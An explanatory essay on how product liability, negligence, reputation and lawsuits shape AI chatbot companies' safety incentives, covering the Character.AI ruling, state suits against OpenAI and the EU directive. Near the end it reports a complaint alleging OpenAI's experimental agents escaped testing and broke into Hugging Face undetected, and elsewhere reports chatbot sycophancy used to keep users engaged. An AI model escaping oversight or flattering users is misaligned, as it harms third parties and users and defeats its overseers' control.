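Causation is especially hard to prove when the victim was already in danger. Suppose 100 vulnerable users come to serious harm without a safeguard, and 60 of them would have been harmed even with it. The missing safeguard is responsible for 40 cases, but nobody can tell which ones. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Each victim can show only a 40% chance that the missing safeguard did, so all 100 could lose.

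Courts could make up for failed claims by awarding more to the victims who win. When only half of the victims can prove their case, the company would keep the safeguard if each award were more than one and a half times the loss. A cap on damages would prevent this, and larger awards don't help if the company can't pay them.

A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe, so it can ignore any harm that exceeds those assets. Character.AI's buyer agreed to pay little more than a dollar in cash per account, which is less than the $4 of harm per user in the example. Liability can give such firms an advantage. A firm with 10 million users and $2 million to lose risks 20 cents per user by dropping the safeguard, and can spend some of the $3 it gains per user on winning users from a careful rival.

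Compulsory insurance is one remedy. An insurer that has to pay the full $4 has a reason to inspect the safeguards that users can't see and to charge careless companies more. Courts could also hold a wealthier company responsible, such as the one that supplied the underlying AI model.

Sometimes the user can't pay. Hay and Spier (2003), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, find that users alone should be liable for the harm they do if they have enough money to pay for it. When they don't, users take too little care and products have too few safety features. A later version, which Daughety and Reinganum describe, recommends making the manufacturer pay whatever the user can't. If someone with $5,000 did $50,000 of harm with an AI-made intimate image, the AI company would owe $45,000. This would give the company a reason to protect people who have never used its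 product.

Companies can also try to avoid liability through their terms of service. *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2020) models a market in which some people get more out of a product but also have more accidents with it. If these people still benefit more than others after accounting for the accidents, the firm disclaims liability and invests too little in safety. This is likely because the customers it is closest to losing are light users, who are rarely in danger and so would gain little from a promise of compensation. Someone who uses a chatbot only for recipes may be such a customer.

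### How much can reputation contribute?

A company needs less threat of liability to invest in safety if it also fears for its reputation. In *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, Chen and Hua (2017) model competing firms and find that partial liability combined with concern for reputation can lead firms to invest in safety. In their model, full liability may make customers less careful because they expect compensation.

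In the running example, suppose the company expects to lose $1.20 of future profit per user by dropping the safeguard. Liability then has to outweigh only the remaining $1.80 of its gain, which requires making the company pay for 45% of the harm. The other rows use made-up figures to show the directions in which competition can change this share, according to Chen and Hua.

| Situation | Gain from dropping the safeguard | Future profit at risk | Share of harm the company must expect to pay |
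|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3.00 | $1.20 | 45% |
| Products become more alike | $3.00 | $0.40 | 65% |
| More competitors, and the gain hardly changes | $2.80 | $0.60 | 55% |
| More competitors, and the gain shrinks a lot | $2.00 | $0.60 | 35% |

When products become more alike, prices fall and a good reputation earns less, so more liability is needed to keep products safe. Adding competitors also makes a reputation less valuable, but it can reduce what a firm saves by cutting safety. The 2015 working paper by Chen and Hua reports that these savings fall as competitors are added, while the published version finds that they can rise or fall. In both versions, adding competitors can increase or decrease the amount of liability needed.

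The argument for leaving some of the loss with users is stronger for some hidden properties than for others. A tenant who could recover every loss from bad legal advice would have less reason to check the advice, but a person in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to become more careful because the law offers less compensation.

Reputation and liability can also reinforce each other. Users may never learn of a failure in a private conversation unless someone sues, and a lawsuit can bring out internal records that no reviewer could obtain. A case that settles early on secret terms reveals less.

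### Should a court have to find carelessness?

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The rule fails when courts can't tell how careful the company was. Daughety and Reinganum conclude that damages must then depend on whether harm occurred, and that strict liability is better than no liability unless legal costs are extremely high.

Courts can learn a lot about how careful a chatbot company was from saved conversations, test results and managers' messages. They could establish that it tested a model for only one week. They would find it much harder to decide whether the company should have assigned four engineering teams, rather than two, to work on long conversations, or whether the training put too much weight on warmth. A company that expects a negligence suit has a reason to improve whatever a court is likely to examine, just as it would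 prepare for a public test.

Negligence and strict liability are closer in practice than in theory. If a company doesn't know how much care a court will demand, each extra precaution lowers its chance of losing, so a negligence rule works much like strict liability. American law also applies strict liability mainly to faults in individual items, such as a mouse in a soda bottle. For faults in a design shared by every unit, such as the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, courts mostly use something like negligence. A safeguard that weakens in long conversations seems closer to a design fault, so a victim may still have to argue about what the company should have done.

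Negligence has one advantage if a company has market power. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1983) studies buyers who underestimate a product's dangers. Suppose a subscription costs $10 to provide with proper safeguards and still causes $4 of expected harm, but users think the harm is only $1.

| | Competitive market | Company that adds a $3 markup |
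|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Price of $14 | Price of $17 |
| Negligence, with a careful company | Price of $10, plus $1 of harm that users expect | Price of $13, plus $1 of harm that users expect |

The true cost of the subscription is $14. In a competitive market, users pay exactly that under strict liability, while negligence makes the subscription seem cheaper than it is. When a firm with market power adds the markup, strict liability pushes the price too high and too few people subscribe. Under negligence, users' underestimate of the cost cancels the markup. Polinsky and Rogerson find that with even more market power, having no liability may be best, because the benefit of extra sales can outweigh the harm from accidents.

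This is a weak reason for lenient liability rules for a free chatbot. Price doesn't keep anyone from using it, and in some cases the extra use causes the harm.

Liability also affects what a company does when it discovers a danger after release, as OpenAI did with long conversations. In Daughety and Reinganum's analysis, a firm that isn't liable doesn't warn its customers, even if a warning would let them avoid the harm. Strict liability or a legal duty to warn gives it a reason to disclose the danger if the harm is large enough.

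### The case against broad liability

Polinsky and Shavell, the best-known critics of product liability, object mainly to its cost. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), they cite studies showing that for every dollar accident victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. They argue that buyers already punish unsafe products, regulators set safety standards, and insurance often compensates victims, so liability deserves credit only for what it adds to these. They report that liability had not measurably improved safety for any of the several widely sold products that researchers had studied.

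Suppose a chatbot's safeguard costs $1 per user and prevents $4 of harm, but $2 of harm remains. If the company keeps the safeguard only because of liability, liability produces a gain of $3 per user before legal expenses. Compensating victims for the remaining harm takes somewhat more than $2 in legal expenses, so liability is still worthwhile. If the company would have kept the safeguard anyway, the legal expenses produce no extra safety.

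The need for liability therefore depends on whether the market would have protected the safeguard without it. Daughety and Reinganum (2016) argue in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* that the case against liability relies heavily on buyers being able to see how careful a firm is. If they can't, a firm that faces no liability invests nothing in safety. The paper also argues that even when buyers can see everything, the choice of liability rule affects safety if harm grows faster than use. This could apply to chatbots, since the tenth hour of a conversation may be riskier than the first.

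Polinsky and Shavell are most skeptical of product liability for widely sold products, because faults in those products attract attention. ChatGPT is very widely sold, and its users noticed within days when it became overly flattering in April 2025. They were slower to expose the weakness of its crisis safeguards in long conversations. Popularity draws attention to faults that many people experience, but a crisis safeguard can fail without most users seeing it.

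Polinsky and Shavell's article also supports liability in more cases than its title suggests. They consider liability more useful for products that are not widely sold, which would include a small companion app. They think the case for it is even stronger when a firm harms people who aren't its customers, since those people can't punish it by leaving. This supports letting people sue over intimate images that others made of them. In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, the law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky read the article as an argument for abolishing consumers' claims over all widely sold products. Polinsky and Shavell objected to that reading in a rejoinder, and they had written in the original article that it wasn't an immediate call to change the law.

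In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that low to moderate liability costs went with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. This partly answers another objection, that the fear of lawsuits discourages new products. Liability can also change what firms try to invent. In a model that Daughety and Reinganum describe, firms without liability look for ways to cut production costs at the expense of safety, while strictly liable firms look for ways to reduce accidents. When users cannot see safety flaws, firms already have too much incentive to cut costs at the expense of safety.

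### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts have only begun to decide whether these rules apply to chatbots. Character.AI argued in Megan Garcia's case that its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On May 21, 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

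The ruling's examples of design are the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems and the characters' human mannerisms. It contrasts these with complaints about what the characters said, including their remarks about suicide. This distinction creates a problem for crisis safeguards, the most important hidden property. They are part of the design, but when one fails, the evidence is a conversation. A family would have to argue that the company built a system whose safeguards weaken over time, instead of objecting to particular replies.

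In the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman rejects the distinction. Goldman argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does, that its design is a form of expression, and that only physical goods are products. Goldman also considered online age-check requirements unconstitutional. A month after the Character AI ruling, the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic websites, which weakens that objection but doesn't settle it for chatbots. The judge in the Character AI case had declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

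The ruling also let Garcia pursue Google, partly as the maker of one of the chatbot's components. If other courts agree, a startup's lack of money would matter less, because victims could recover from its supplier. The supplier would also have a reason to check how the startup used its model. Goldman fears that suppliers would instead stop letting other companies build on their models, which would leave the market to a few large firms.

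None of this binds other courts. The court decided only that Garcia's allegations were worth hearing, and the parties settled before a jury could consider them.

### The cases against OpenAI

Many of the private lawsuits against OpenAI are now in a single coordinated proceeding in California, No. 5431. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law had helped bring a dozen cases in California's courts and filed four more on October 14, 2026, which it expected to join the proceeding. Coordination may help establish causation, because a court can more easily tell whether the same safeguard failed repeatedly when it sees many families' conversations. Users of companion chatbots can also sue under California's SB 243.

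The states have mostly taken a different approach. On the same day, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had done so in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI had no good grounds for saying its products were safe. They object to the company's suggested ages for its app (12 and up or 13 and up), its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and guardrails that are easy to get around. They also accuse OpenAI of releasing one model after another with too little testing, and of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to keep people engaged. Oregon followed in November with a suit over child safety (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*).

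A state that sues over deception may not have to prove that a chatbot caused anyone's death, and the penalties don't have to match the harm. In New Mexico's case against Meta, they came to $5,000 per violation. If a court counted each misled user as one violation, a 0.1% chance of that penalty would have an expected cost of $5 per user, more than the $3 the company gains in the running example. But as with fines for false claims, the company could avoid the penalty by making no promises about safety.

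Competition does not reliably stop misleading promises. In Scheffman and Appelbaum's model, competing firms may profit by spending money to make buyers overestimate reliability. Correcting an overestimate is never profitable, because the firm would have to pay for the advertising and then lower its price or offer a better guarantee. Scheffman and Appelbaum note that their basic model leaves out reputation and false-advertising laws, both of which would discourage deception.

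The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed on November 16, concerns a different danger. It centers on the July attack in which OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI left out safeguards during testing, missed signs that the agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it strictly controlled such tests. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims.

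California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Nuisance law could cover a kind of hidden risk that disclosure to users misses, because the victim was another company and the danger arose before any product reached the public.

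### Europe's new rules, and what Congress could change

The European Union has settled the question that troubled the court in Florida. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, even free ones if they supply them commercially. Several of its provisions deal with the weaknesses in the worked example:

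- **Proof:** a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim who shows that a defect or its causal role is likely can benefit from a presumption, which the company may try to rebut.
- **Caps:** the directive drops the old option for countries to cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products.
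- **Waivers:** a company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability.
- **Updates:** a company can be liable for a defect that it introduces in an update, or that it fails to fix with one needed for safety.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property and data. Someone whose only loss from bad legal advice is money has no claim under it. A company can also usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but its own failure to look is no defense. The directive doesn't count information as a product, so companies may again argue that the harm came from a chatbot's words rather than from a product. A company with no assets can't pay compensation, though importers and other businesses in the supply chain may have to in some cases.

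In the United States, states set most liability law, but Congress can override them. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Goldman had thought the moratorium might protect AI companies from suits like Garcia's, depending on its final wording. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't abolish state liability law by itself, and states have continued to sue.

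In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people and state attorneys general sue developers over defective designs. Section 230, an older federal law, protects online services from liability for what other people post, but courts have barely tested whether it protects a company whose own chatbot writes the text.

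### Which hidden properties liability reaches

| Rule | What it can reach | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| US product liability | Design choices, such as missing age checks, that injure an identifiable person | Harm that a court blames on the chatbot's words |
| Negligence | Skipped tests and ignored warnings that left a record | Poor choices that left no record |
| State deception suits | Safeguards that a company promised but didn't provide | Companies that promised nothing |
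| Public nuisance suits | Dangerous testing that affects the public | Most failures in private conversations |
| EU directive | Defects that injure body or mind | Bad advice that costs only money |

Very large harms are a problem for all of these rules. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which could exceed what even a leading developer can pay, so every company is partly judgment-proof for a disaster of that size.

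Harms that are small for each person also rarely lead to lawsuits. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives. If each of 100 million users suffered $5 worth of harm like this, the total would be $500 million, but no user would hire a lawyer over $5 or be able to show that the chatbot was to blame. A state can sue without an individual plaintiff, and the eight states have made sycophancy part of their case. They would still need evidence of its effects on people, which now comes mostly from experiments.
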